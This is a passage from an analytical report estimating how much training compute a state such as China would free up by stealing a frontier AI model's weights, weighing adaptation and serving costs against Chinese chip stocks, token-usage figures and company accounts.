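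The data is harder still to recover. Even for V4-Pro, whose developer is unusually open, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". Someone with the weights can't look up which texts the developer threw out, the order in which the model saw the rest, the problems and graders used in reinforcement learning, or what the developer tried that didn't work.

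A state that copies the stolen model's architecture, meaning its layout of layers and connections, doesn't need to run experiments to choose one. This could save a lot of compute. Heim calls new ideas "compute multipliers" because a better design gets more out of the same chips, and he noted that OpenAI had not released its architectures since GPT-4. If the state cancels a final training run because it has the stolen model, it can also skip the small-scale trial runs that would have tested whether the training would work.

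It does much less for experiments aimed at the state's next model. To train a better model than the stolen one, the state needs its own data and its own training recipe, and it has to test both. It may even need some experiments it hadn't planned, to find out how a design that worked for OpenAI behaves with Chinese data on different chips. (A thief who also took the training code and the researchers' notes could skip more of this.)

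In the same interview, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, asked Heim whether advances in AI are like recipes that anyone can copy, or depend on tacit knowledge that people acquire only by doing the work. Heim said stolen blueprints are not enough in chipmaking, where newcomers learn from experienced technicians over many test runs. He thought tacit knowledge might matter less in AI because the field is much younger. If he's right, a state that skips experiments loses little know-how. But his point applies to a state that has the training recipe, which stolen weights don't include.

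Chinese developers may also have made part of this saving already. Denain and Wu argue that a company behind the frontier should be able to learn what works from the leaders, skip many experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. Publications, rumours and the outputs of American models all help, and a theft saves nothing on experiments a developer would already skip. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude on a large scale, fits the prediction because it puts a higher share of its research compute into final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. If Z.ai spends nearly 88% of its research compute on something other than final runs, a theft may still save much of that compute. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

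The value of e therefore depends on what the state wants. If it only wants to match the stolen model and then stop for a while, most of its experiments become unnecessary, and e may even be more than one half. If it wants to keep building better models, e is probably much smaller, and f is closer to 0.12 than to 0.56. China's leading developers seem closer to the second case, because they compete with one another to release new models.

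### What adapting the model costs

A stolen model comes set up for its owner's chips and customers, but it can be moved to other chips. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). However, Anthropic's engineers had to make Claude work on each of them, and the software they use isn't part of the weights.

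Number formats are a typical difficulty when moving a model to different chips. DeepSeek distributes V4-Pro with some weights in 4 bits and most others in 8, which saves memory. A chip without hardware for those formats can still run the model if engineers convert the weights, though storing them in 16 bits takes two to four times the memory. NVIDIA lists its 2020 A100 chip, which handles neither format directly, among those that can run V4-Pro. Such work takes skilled people and many tests, but probably few chip-hours compared with a training run.

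Changing what the model does takes more compute. A Chinese ministry might want a stolen American model to write better Chinese, keep to the official line on politics and work with the ministry's own software. Light retraining on a modest set of examples would be enough for some of this. DeepSeek's changes to its own V3 model suggest how much compute a deeper change might take. *DeepSeek V4*, an online summary of the company's models, reports that DeepSeek made V3.2 by training V3 on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the original 14.8 trillion. This gave the model a new attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to the earlier ones). Post-training then used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training.

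Percentages like these are manageable for a developer working on a model of its own size, but much less so for a thief working on a far larger one. If Astra took 10²⁷ FLOP, retraining it with 1% of that compute would take 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than all of V4-Pro's pre-training. DeepSeek would then spend everything it saved by cancelling its own run on adapting the stolen model. Post-training at 10% would take as much compute as ten such runs. A thief with only as much compute as a Chinese developer would have to use the stolen model largely unchanged, or accept that d cancels most of the saving from the final run.

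The state could spread its pre-training compute over several years of releases, because one good pre-trained model can be the basis for many of them. DeepSeek released R1, an updated R1, V3.1 and V3.2 on the V3 design before it introduced a new architecture with V4, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. This reuse also limits how much compute a theft can save. A stolen base model would have replaced one of DeepSeek's large pre-training runs over that period, not one for every release.

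### If the state trains its own models anyway

A state may have good reasons to continue a training run even if a stolen model could replace it. A stolen model quickly becomes outdated. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that trend continues, a frontier run a year from now will use five times as much compute as was used to train a frontier model stolen today. Unless the state expects to steal again, it needs developers who can train the next model themselves, and training this one keeps them in practice.

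Secrecy would also limit how much training compute a stolen model saves. Chinese developers could hardly publish OpenAI's weights as they do their own, so they would have to keep training models to keep releasing open ones. A state that wanted to hide the theft would withhold the stolen weights from most of its companies, so their training plans would not change.

If a developer cancels a run because the stolen model makes it pointless, and uses the chips for a more ambitious run, the theft has still freed those chips. They count towards f even though the developer's training budget hasn't shrunk. The avoided share is near zero only if "carry on" means going through with the same run and experiments the developer had planned before the theft. Then a and e are both close to zero, and any compute used to adapt the stolen model makes f slightly negative.

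## How many chips does serving a stolen model take?

Stealing a model saves training compute once, but running it takes chip time for every token. Corvino's estimate of China's training pool implies that theft would free only about 72,000 H100-equivalents, even under a generous assumption about the share of training it replaces. Whether serving the model would use up that many chips depends on how many tokens people want and how many each chip can process.

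### The cost of one token

A finished model only makes predictions, so each token takes two operations per active parameter instead of the six in training. A chip's speed is therefore:

tokens per second per chip = (top speed × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Suppose the stolen model has 100 billion active parameters, about twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each token then takes 200 billion operations. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 10% utilisation, it processes roughly 500 tokens a second, or 43 million a day.

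These inputs are illustrative. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many active parameters their best models have, and the 10% is a guess that needs checking against real services.

### Memory, long texts and caching

A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for its own memory. It has to read the active weights before it can use them, and an H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At two bytes per weight, 100 billion weights take 0.06 seconds. If the chip worked for one user at a time, it would produce about 17 tokens a second and use less than 1% of its arithmetic power. (That many weights wouldn't fit on a single H100, but the ratio is the same for a group of chips.)

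Operators get around this by batching, which means reading the weights once and applying them to many users' requests together. Leaving aside communication between chips, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the time for each step of generation as the larger of two quantities:

- reading time = bytes per weight × parameters ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)
- arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ (chips × operations per second)

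A larger batch increases the arithmetic time but not the time needed to read the weights from memory. On an H100 with two-byte weights, the two times are equal at about 300 requests. Another request adds almost no time until the batch reaches that size, after which each one adds the full time needed for 200 billion operations per token.

Models like V4-Pro need even bigger batches because different tokens use different weights, so operators spread one copy over many chips and send it heavy traffic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a setup for DeepSeek's models that typically uses 160 Ascend chips just to generate responses. A state with few users couldn't fill such a system and would get fewer tokens from each chip.

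The operator also chooses how long users wait. Bigger batches produce more tokens per chip but deliver them to each user more slowly, a trade-off that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treat as basic to every serving system. An intelligence agency processing a million documents overnight can accept slower answers than the operator of a public chatbot can.

The two-operations rule leaves out attention, which requires more computation as the text gets longer. Operators store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, but the cache takes up memory that could have held other users' requests. In DeepSeek's service, each output token was generated with an average of 4,989 earlier tokens in the cache, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, repeatedly reread what they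 have already gathered, so their texts can become very long.

Caching also works across requests. If thousands of them begin with the same instructions or the same document, the operator can process that opening once and keep the result on disk.

### What DeepSeek got from its chips

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reposts figures DeepSeek published for 24 hours of its own service in February 2025. DeepSeek ran V3 and R1, which each have 37 billion active parameters, on an average of 1,814 H800s. (An H800 does the same arithmetic as an H100 but has slower connections to other chips.) The service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion, a combined 428 million tokens per chip per day, which is ten times the illustrative figure.

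The smaller model accounts for a factor of 2.7. Caching accounts for another factor of 1.8, because 342 billion of the input tokens were already on disk and needed little work. The rest comes from utilisation. The chips processed the remaining tokens at about 21% of their 16-bit top speed, roughly double the guess of 10%. DeepSeek did much of this arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle twice as fast, so they reached only about 10% of that higher limit.

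Each output token took about five times as much machine time as an input token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that an eight-chip machine handled 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second. Output made up 22% of the tokens but, at those rates, took 58% of the machine time. A stolen model that reasons at length before answering would therefore need more chips than one would estimate from its total token count.

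DeepSeek served its models on 278 machines at the busiest time of day and 227 on average, and moved the spare ones to research and training at night. So at least one developer does what Heim had guessed. If DeepSeek had reserved all 278 machines around the clock, serving would have taken 23% more chip time.

Tests suggest that H20s are better at serving models than their arithmetic power implies. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model, running on H100s, handled 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second on each eight-chip machine. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports figures of 16,500 and 5,700 for H20s at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company. An H20 therefore delivered 26% to 32% of an H100's throughput with 15% of its arithmetic power, although the requests in the H20 test were twice as long.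 China's 1.5 million H20s have the arithmetic power of 224,000 H100s, but on these results they could do the serving work of 380,000 to 470,000.

### How many tokens does China use?

The market research firm IDC expects China's model-service market to handle 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026, or about 110 trillion a day (*China Is Leading the AI Supercycle*, 2026).

IDC's count of China's token consumption covers only part of the country's use, although CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) presents it as the national total. The count mainly covers companies' calls to models on public clouds, according to Cheng's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. It leaves out ByteDance's Doubao chatbot and the models ByteDance runs inside Douyin. It also leaves out customers who rent servers and run open models on them,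 according to KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?*. IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens for 2025. The official total, reported in Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), was about 21,100 trillion, or about eleven times as many.

China's official count of AI token use had passed 500 trillion a day by June 2026, according to WAM's *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (2026). This number is harder to trust than IDC's. When officials announced 140 trillion a day in March, *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (Zhang, 2026) noted that no independent data was available to verify it. ByteDance said in April that its Doubao models handled over 120 trillion a day, and Yicai's *火山引擎总裁谭待：豆包大模型日均Tokens使用量已突破180万亿* (2026) reported 180 trillion in June. If all these figures are right, token use in China outside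 Doubao rose from about 20 trillion a day to 320 trillion in roughly three months. It seems more likely that the official count changed in scope.

SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* also attributes most of Doubao's total traffic to AI-generated video, which a stolen language model would not replace.

The table shows how many H100s or H800s would be needed if all the traffic in each count went to a single model.

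| Basis for the estimate | Tokens per chip per day | IDC's count (110 trillion a day) | Official count (500 trillion a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: 100 billion active parameters, 10% utilisation | 43 million | 2.5 million chips | 11.6 million chips |
| Illustrative: 30 billion active parameters, 10% utilisation | 144 million | 0.8 million chips | 3.5 million chips |
| DeepSeek's measured day, 37 billion active parameters | 428 million | 0.26 million chips | 1.2 million chips |
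| DeepSeek's day scaled to 100 billion active parameters | 158 million | 0.7 million chips | 3.2 million chips |

The first row can't describe what China does today. Serving even IDC's narrow count of tokens would take 2.5 million chips, nearly as many as Zakaria thinks China has in total. IDC also forecasts that providers will earn 18.6 billion yuan, or about $2.6 billion, from those tokens in 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its own accounts, that would rent about 150,000 H800s for the year. Providers may well sell below cost, but a seventeenth of cost is implausible. Most Chinese traffic must go to smaller models or be served from a cache.

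The last row is the best guide for a stolen model with 100 billion active parameters, because it starts from a real service. If the thief's engineers are as good as DeepSeek's, and users repeat themselves as often as DeepSeek's do, moving IDC's market to the stolen model would take 0.7 million chips, nearly 40% of the H100-equivalents inside China.

Moving everything in the official count to the stolen model would take 3.2 million H100s, more than China's whole stock including rented chips. Internet Info Agency (2026) more recently reported that China's AI computing capacity reached 2.4 million petaFLOPS in June 2026, up 51% in six months. (A petaFLOPS is a million billion operations a second.) If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which the announcement didn't specify, it equals about 2.4 million H100s, which is still too few. So China could not serve a stolen frontier model of this size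 to all its users, and someone would have to decide who gets it.

### The serving multiplier

How much serving grows after a theft depends on the serving multiplier, m. The serving load is the cost per task times the number of tasks, so:

m = (cost per task after ÷ cost per task before) × (tasks after ÷ tasks before)

A task is whatever the user wants done, such as writing a working program or translating a report. The chip time it takes depends on the compute per token, the tokens in each attempt, the number of attempts, and how efficiently the chips run the model.

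m compares the serving load after a theft with what the load would have been on the same date without the theft. Comparing the load before and after the theft would mislead, because Chinese usage is growing so fast. If serving doubles in the six months after a theft but would have doubled anyway, m is 1.

A stolen frontier model could easily need more chip time per task than the Chinese model it replaces, because it probably has more active parameters and may reason for longer. Engineers would also be running it on Chinese chips for the first time. Developers often serve models with a program called vLLM, and Huawei's chips need a separate version of it. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that this version has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips. Until engineers close such gaps, each chip will produce fewer tokens than its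 arithmetic power would allow.

The number of tasks would probably rise too. Tencent said that its Hunyuan 3 model received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as Hunyuan 2, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Better models clearly attract work, but this ratio isn't an estimate of m, because many of the calls may have come from users of Tencent's older models and the whole market had grown in the meantime. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports that average prices in China almost doubled between late 2025 and 2026 while usage rose severalfold, so demand doesn't seem close to satisfied.

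Other effects reduce m. A more capable model fails less often, so users make fewer attempts, and it may also reach the answer in fewer steps. When Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026, it used nearly half as many tokens per attempt on a test of agents, scored higher, and cost 58% less per task, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. If cost is proportional to chip time and people bring the same tasks, this drop alone makes m about 0.42.

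The thief can also modify the stolen model to run on fewer chips. One way is to train it to stop reasoning once it has done enough. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that this cut a small model's output on school mathematics problems by 12% on Huawei chips, with no loss of accuracy. Another is quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers rely on it heavily, but that very low precision can make a model worse. Quantisation also helps less on some chips. Huawei's 910B has to convert compressed weights on units that are slower than its main arithmetic units, a bottleneck that *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) tries to remove. Chinese developers' more efficient forms of attention would be harder to add, because the thief would have to retrain the model.

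The simplest way to keep m low is to ration access, as DeepSeek did with its free users in November 2026.

These effects multiply, so the same stolen model could give very different values of m. The ratios below are invented.

| After the theft, relative to before | Open to everyone | Compressed and rationed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per token | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Attempts per task | 0.7 | 0.6 |
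| Extra chip time on unfamiliar hardware | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Number of tasks | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Serving multiplier (m) | 3.8 | 0.8 |

In the rationed case, the state gets a better model into use and has chips left over for training, but it may not be able to keep m that low for long. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, told an interviewer that "lower costs can give rise to more applications", and he cut prices on that theory. If each task takes half as much chip time and users bring twice as many tasks, m is back at 1.

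### Does expensive serving make weights less worth stealing?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that it does, at least somewhat. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from the observation that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each request, instead of by training a bigger model. His argument runs as follows:

1. The compute used to train frontier models levels off at about the level of GPT-5.
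2. The compute used to answer requests grows a hundredfold.
3. A thief gets the weights for free but still has to pay for all that serving.
4. The thief wants to use the model at scale, so serving makes up most of the total cost.
5. Getting the weights for free therefore saves the thief relatively little.

Ord made the case more strongly in an earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He supposed there that training would level off at GPT-4, and wrote that the value of a theft is just the cost of training such a model, which had been falling about fourfold a year. In the later report, he moves the plateau to GPT-5 and says only that weights become "somewhat" less valuable to protect. He presents the plateau in both as a scenario, not a prediction.

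By 2026, the idea of a plateau looks wrong. GPT-5's relatively small training run was consistent with it when Ord wrote, but GPT-6 Astra's training run used 35 to 50 times the compute commonly estimated for GPT-4. Chinese models are growing too. Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* reports that developers keep spending more on training and adding parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters.

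Stolen weights contain the results of both pre-training and reinforcement learning, so a thief has little reason to care how the developer divided compute between them. This weakens the objection that Ord was mainly concerned with pre-training, while much of the recent growth may have gone into reinforcement learning. He notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for each when training Grok 4.

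The hundredfold growth in serving is harder to check. Ord's figure is for compute per request, whereas China's token counts show only that total use has grown enormously. Agents use far more compute per request than chatbots, but developers are working hard to reduce it, as Qwen4-Max shows.

Even without a plateau, Ord is right about a thief who serves the model commercially. If all of IDC's market moved to the stolen model and occupied 0.7 million chips, serving would use about 17 million chip-hours a day and would pass the total for Astra's training run in five or six weeks. V4-Pro's pre-training, the kind of run a Chinese developer might actually cancel, equals about a day of this serving or less.

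But a state like China would need most of that serving compute anyway, because its companies already serve their own models to the same customers. Ord compares the compute for training with all the compute for serving, whereas the state's training programme would lose only the extra compute that serving the stolen model adds.

Ord's argument also doesn't apply to a thief who wants to use the model only a little. A ministry running the stolen model on 1,000 chips would need more than 60 years to use as many chip-hours as OpenAI used to train Astra. It could start with far fewer chips, because a model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits per weight, fits in the memory of 19 H100s, with slightly more needed for the users' text. Ord makes an exception for this kind of thief, giving the example of someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon. For a handful of tasks like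 that, being able to run the model for longer on each one makes stolen weights more useful, because even a weaker model might then be good enough. A research programme that uses the model sparingly would benefit in the same way.

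## What have developers short of chips done with models they did not train?

No one has observed how a state divides its chips after stealing a model, but many companies have obtained good models without paying to train them. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else gets roughly what a thief would get, a fully trained model. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as the leading American models, and Chinese companies and government offices rushed to run it.

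The spread of R1 is better evidence of how serving grows when nobody limits it than of how it would grow after a theft. Open weights are legal to download, so thousands of organisations can run the same model, on rented foreign chips if they like, and can ask its developer for help. A state with stolen weights would probably let only a few trusted organisations hold them. It might also put an intelligence agency's work ahead of paying customers, which no company adopting R1 had to do.

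### The idle chips that R1 put to work

In 2024, Chinese internet companies and telecoms carriers bought large numbers of domestic AI chips, then found that users didn't want them. Data centres kept the chips mostly as backup. Zhou Zhengang, a vice president at IDC China, told Yicai that once R1 spread, all of them came into use in the first quarter of 2025.

"All" is probably an exaggeration, and Zhou didn't say how many chips he meant. IDC later reported that the carriers' existing AI capacity filled up quickly in the first half of that year, according to Stock News' *IDC* (2025), but this comes from the same firm, so it isn't independent confirmation. Still, the claim is plausible because weaker chips are suited to serving models. DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train much smaller models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, gives their sizes as 1.5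 billion to 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware.

If idle chips did the extra work, it used electricity and some engineers' time but took nothing from training. The formula for net freed compute would still count the whole increase in serving as a loss.

IDC's figures on the generative-AI computing capacity that Chinese customers rent from cloud providers allow a rough check on whether training shrank anyway. Training took 76% of this market in 2024, according to GMT Eight's *Global AI Investment* (2026). China Innovation Watch's *China AI IaaS spend jumps 165%* (2025) puts that year's training spending at 10.68 billion yuan, which implies a total of about 14 billion yuan, with 3.4 billion spent on inference. In the first half of 2025 the market reached 16.68 billion yuan, with 58% spent on training and 42% on inference.

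| Spending on rented generative-AI capacity | Average half-year in 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.3 billion yuan | 9.7 billion yuan |
| Inference | 1.7 billion yuan | 7.0 billion yuan |
| Inference share | 24% | 42% |

Inference spending roughly quadrupled, while training spending rose by about 80%. IDC says that rental prices were fairly stable in 2025, so the extra money probably went to renting more chips. Training's share fell by 18 percentage points in the months when R1 was spreading fastest, but customers were still renting far more training capacity than before.

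The falling share is not evidence that serving crowded out training. R1 may still have displaced some training, because training might have grown even faster without it, and the figures leave out the chips that companies such as ByteDance own and use for their own models.

R1 may also have reduced training by making some companies' models pointless. According to Dolphin Research's investor analysis *Minimax and Zhipu* (2026), two well-known Chinese start-ups, 01.AI and Baichuan, fell behind after DeepSeek's free model disrupted market prices. A company that can't sell its model has little reason to train the next one. Rocky Cheng, who runs Hong Kong's largest AI computing centre, told Yicai that he expected fewer teams to develop models like R1 and that his centre would plan its next purchases around inference. This saving belongs in f, the avoided share. The chips those companies would have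 used became available to other developers, which may partly explain why total training kept growing.

### Building on someone else's model

Most organisations that adopt an open model don't train it further in any serious way. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, told AFP that very few Chinese companies developing AI applications train specialised models of their own, and that those that do don't need very powerful chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). A company like his has no training to cut, so a free model only adds to the computing it uses for serving.

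Some companies build on the weights of models they did not train. Luong counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The count is a poor measure of the compute used, since a derivative can take just a few hours of light retraining.

The best-documented case of heavy retraining is Composer 2, a model that the American company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor makes a programming tool, and its customers could already choose between models from several companies. Outside developers soon noticed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Cursor had compared possible base models on their coding knowledge and on how efficiently they would run. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so serving it takes fairly little compute.

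Cursor then trained it much further. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's blog, describes continued pre-training on mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in an imitation of the environment where customers would use the model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding test, against 44.2 for the previous version and 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

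Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said about a quarter of the work on Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5, but reports differ on what he was counting. The Decoder says a quarter of the pre-training, while Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* says a quarter of the final model's training compute. Cursor hadn't mentioned Kimi when it launched Composer 2, so Robinson had a reason to stress how much his company had added.

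If the second version is right, Cursor used three times as much compute on further training as Moonshot used on the base. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, or nearly six times what Moonshot used. Cursor put compute into the later stages of training, and increased it from one version to the next, even though the base weights were free.

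This suggests a correction to the earlier estimate of f. The working range of 0.12 to 0.56 assumes that a stolen model replaces every final training run. A developer that uses the weights as a starting point, as Cursor did, replaces only part of one. If the base accounts for a quarter of the compute in the final run, and final runs take about 12% of research compute, as Denain and Wu found at Z.ai, then the saving on final runs is only 3% of research compute. (Cursor itself might not have trained a model from scratch at all, in which case even that 3% isn't a saving.)

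However, a thief couldn't match Cursor's ratio of further training compute to original training compute on a frontier model. Using three times the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra would take three or four months on more than all the chips inside China that suit large training runs. Chinese developers could do what Cursor did with a smaller stolen model, but they already have good open models of that size.

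Cursor also had help that a thief wouldn't get. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership, with the American company Fireworks AI hosting the training and inference. Cursor was also not under sanctions, so it could train more without serving less.

According to The Decoder, Cursor wanted its own model because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Anthropic has to supply the chips when a Cursor customer picks Claude, but Cursor has to pay for them when the customer picks Composer. If Chinese companies that now use American models through proxies switched to a stolen model, some of their work would likewise move onto Chinese chips. The serving multiplier, m, would then rise even if total usage did not.

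Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a closer match to a sanctioned developer, though it reused its own weights. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as the previous version and attributed the improvement mainly to post-training, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). The company claims a 50% gain in coding ability. Like Cursor, it improved its product without training a new base model, though both companies continued to train.

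### When the spare chips ran out

In October 2025, IDC still said that computing capacity was no longer in short supply in China, but a few months later there were complaints of a shortage. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that OpenAI and other American companies put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

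Lin may not have meant only serving. In eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he talks about "meeting daily demand", which sounds like serving. But "delivery requirements", or "delivery demands" in Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*, could also cover training the models that Alibaba has promised to its cloud customers and its own departments. Researchers also rarely think they have enough chips, and Lin was a researcher explaining in public why his team was behind.

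He gave an example from 2023, when his team didn't have enough compute to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion. A developer can keep doing research this way with very few chips, but what works in a small model may fail in a large one.

Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that by April the shortage had led major developers and cloud providers to slow services, ration access and raise prices. It attributed this to demand for AI coding assistants in particular. Z.ai's chief executive said that agents can use tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task.

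The details for each company come from an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page, so they deserve some caution. According to the digest, in January Z.ai cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level. It raised prices in February and March and was refunding subscribers by mid-April. Alibaba's cloud business stopped selling its basic coding package. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao chatbot over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. DeepSeek's service was down for almost 12 hours in late March.

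Alibaba's Qwen unit also suspended non-essential work across its own departments over the same holiday. One passage of the digest says it did this to prioritize training models, while another says only that it wanted to free computing power for models. If the first passage is right, Alibaba was protecting training only weeks after Lin had complained about demand.

These companies did not give every available chip to paying customers, though they could have. Z.ai turned away four-fifths of its usual coding sales, a costly choice for a loss-making start-up. Part of the reason may be that it had no spare chips, or that it was losing money on heavy users. But the decision suggests that developers set a limit on serving, and that extra demand after a theft wouldn't automatically take chips from research.

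Such limits can change within a year, as they did at Tencent. In 2025 the company gave its own uses of AI chips priority over renting them to customers, even though this held back its cloud business. A year later, its chief executive said cloud revenue had grown faster partly because the company "allocated more compute" to selling access to models and renting out chips, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (2026).

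Meanwhile Tencent's AI agent, WorkBuddy, had reached over 100 trillion tokens a day. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) puts WorkBuddy's daily users at over 10 million, which works out to about 10 million tokens per user per day. At the rate DeepSeek measured on its own service, that traffic would occupy about 234,000 H800s. Tencent has since released a small model, Hy4 flash, with 12 billion active parameters, a third of the number in DeepSeek's V3. If all the traffic moved to a model of that size, it would occupy about 76,000 chips by the same calculation.

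Chinese companies have kept serving manageable by using small models like this one. A large stolen model would make serving somewhat harder again, unless it had few users or was used only for tasks that needed a model that large.

In November 2026 training came under further pressure when Washington announced that data centres would need a US licence to rent computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients. The rule puts at risk the rented chips that make up over a third of China's stock. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told investors he expected little harm to cloud revenue, because the cloud business mainly runs inference and needs a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. But the president, Martin Lau, told them the new rules would probably slow the development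 of Tencent's next model.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai also delayed releases after losing access to advanced chips. In both cases, losing good chips hurt training while serving continued, because the two ran on different hardware.

The separation between chips for training and chips for serving may not last. Alibaba told investors in November that it was training its next Qwen model on chips designed in-house, according to Global Times, a state-run newspaper. "Training" can mean anything from full pre-training to late refinement, and Alibaba wants to sell those chips. But if it has managed full pre-training, domestic chips are no longer useful only for serving. Running R1 on them in early 2025 took almost no capacity away from training. If a model were stolen in 2027, all of those chips might already be needed for other work.

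### What share of the stock goes to serving?

No Chinese company publishes its serving share, s, so a national estimate has to combine company accounts, market surveys and workload estimates, which cover different chips at different times.

The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai give the lowest values. Dolphin Research explains that both companies record compute for training and research as research spending, and compute for serving customers as a cost of sales. Training compute was more than half of everything they spent. MiniMax's total spending in the first nine months of 2025 was over five times its revenue, and its cost of sales was less than its revenue, so its cost of sales was under a fifth of the total. Even if all of that fifth had gone on chips, the serving share would be:

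s < 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.09 for Z.ai, which in 2024 spent around ten times its revenue and had a cost of sales of about half its revenue. Both companies were young and had few customers for the size of their research programmes. If they recorded the cost of serving free users under marketing, the true shares were higher. The shares have almost certainly risen since, given how many customers Z.ai was turning away by early 2026.

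IDC's rental figures, which cover a wider group of users, put inference at 42% of the market in the first half of 2025. IDC forecasts that training will fall from 76% of the rental market in 2024 to 23% by 2029, even as spending on it rises almost fourfold to 40.87 billion yuan. That implies growth of about 31% a year for training, against the 103% a year that IDC forecasts for inference. At those rates, inference would not have reached 43% of the market until 2026, so the actual shift was about a year ahead of the forecast. If it stayed a year ahead, inference would make up about 54% of the market in 2026. IDC also expects inference to exceed 70% of demand for AI computing by 2027, according to IT-Online.

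The highest figures are for China as a whole and for its largest companies. Corvino's 77%, in ChinaTalk, is probably too high for this purpose because it includes video recommendations and surveillance. Lin's "vast majority" could mean any share of about 70% or more, if he meant serving alone.

| Basis for the estimate | Serving share (s) |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's accounts, 2024 | below about 0.09 |
| MiniMax's accounts, first nine months of 2025 | below 0.29 |
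| Rented generative-AI capacity, first half of 2025 | 0.42 |
| Same market in 2026, extrapolated | about 0.54 |
| Estimate from China's workloads | 0.77 |
| Lin's remark about Alibaba, January 2026 | perhaps 0.7 or more |

A reasonable range for China in late 2026 is 0.5 to 0.8, with 0.65 as a working value. The start-ups' accounts are too old, and the companies too small, to justify a national figure much below 0.5. The top of the range should be discounted somewhat because market surveys include research inference in "inference". All of these figures are shares of chips in use or under contract, so idle chips must be subtracted from the stock before the shares are applied.

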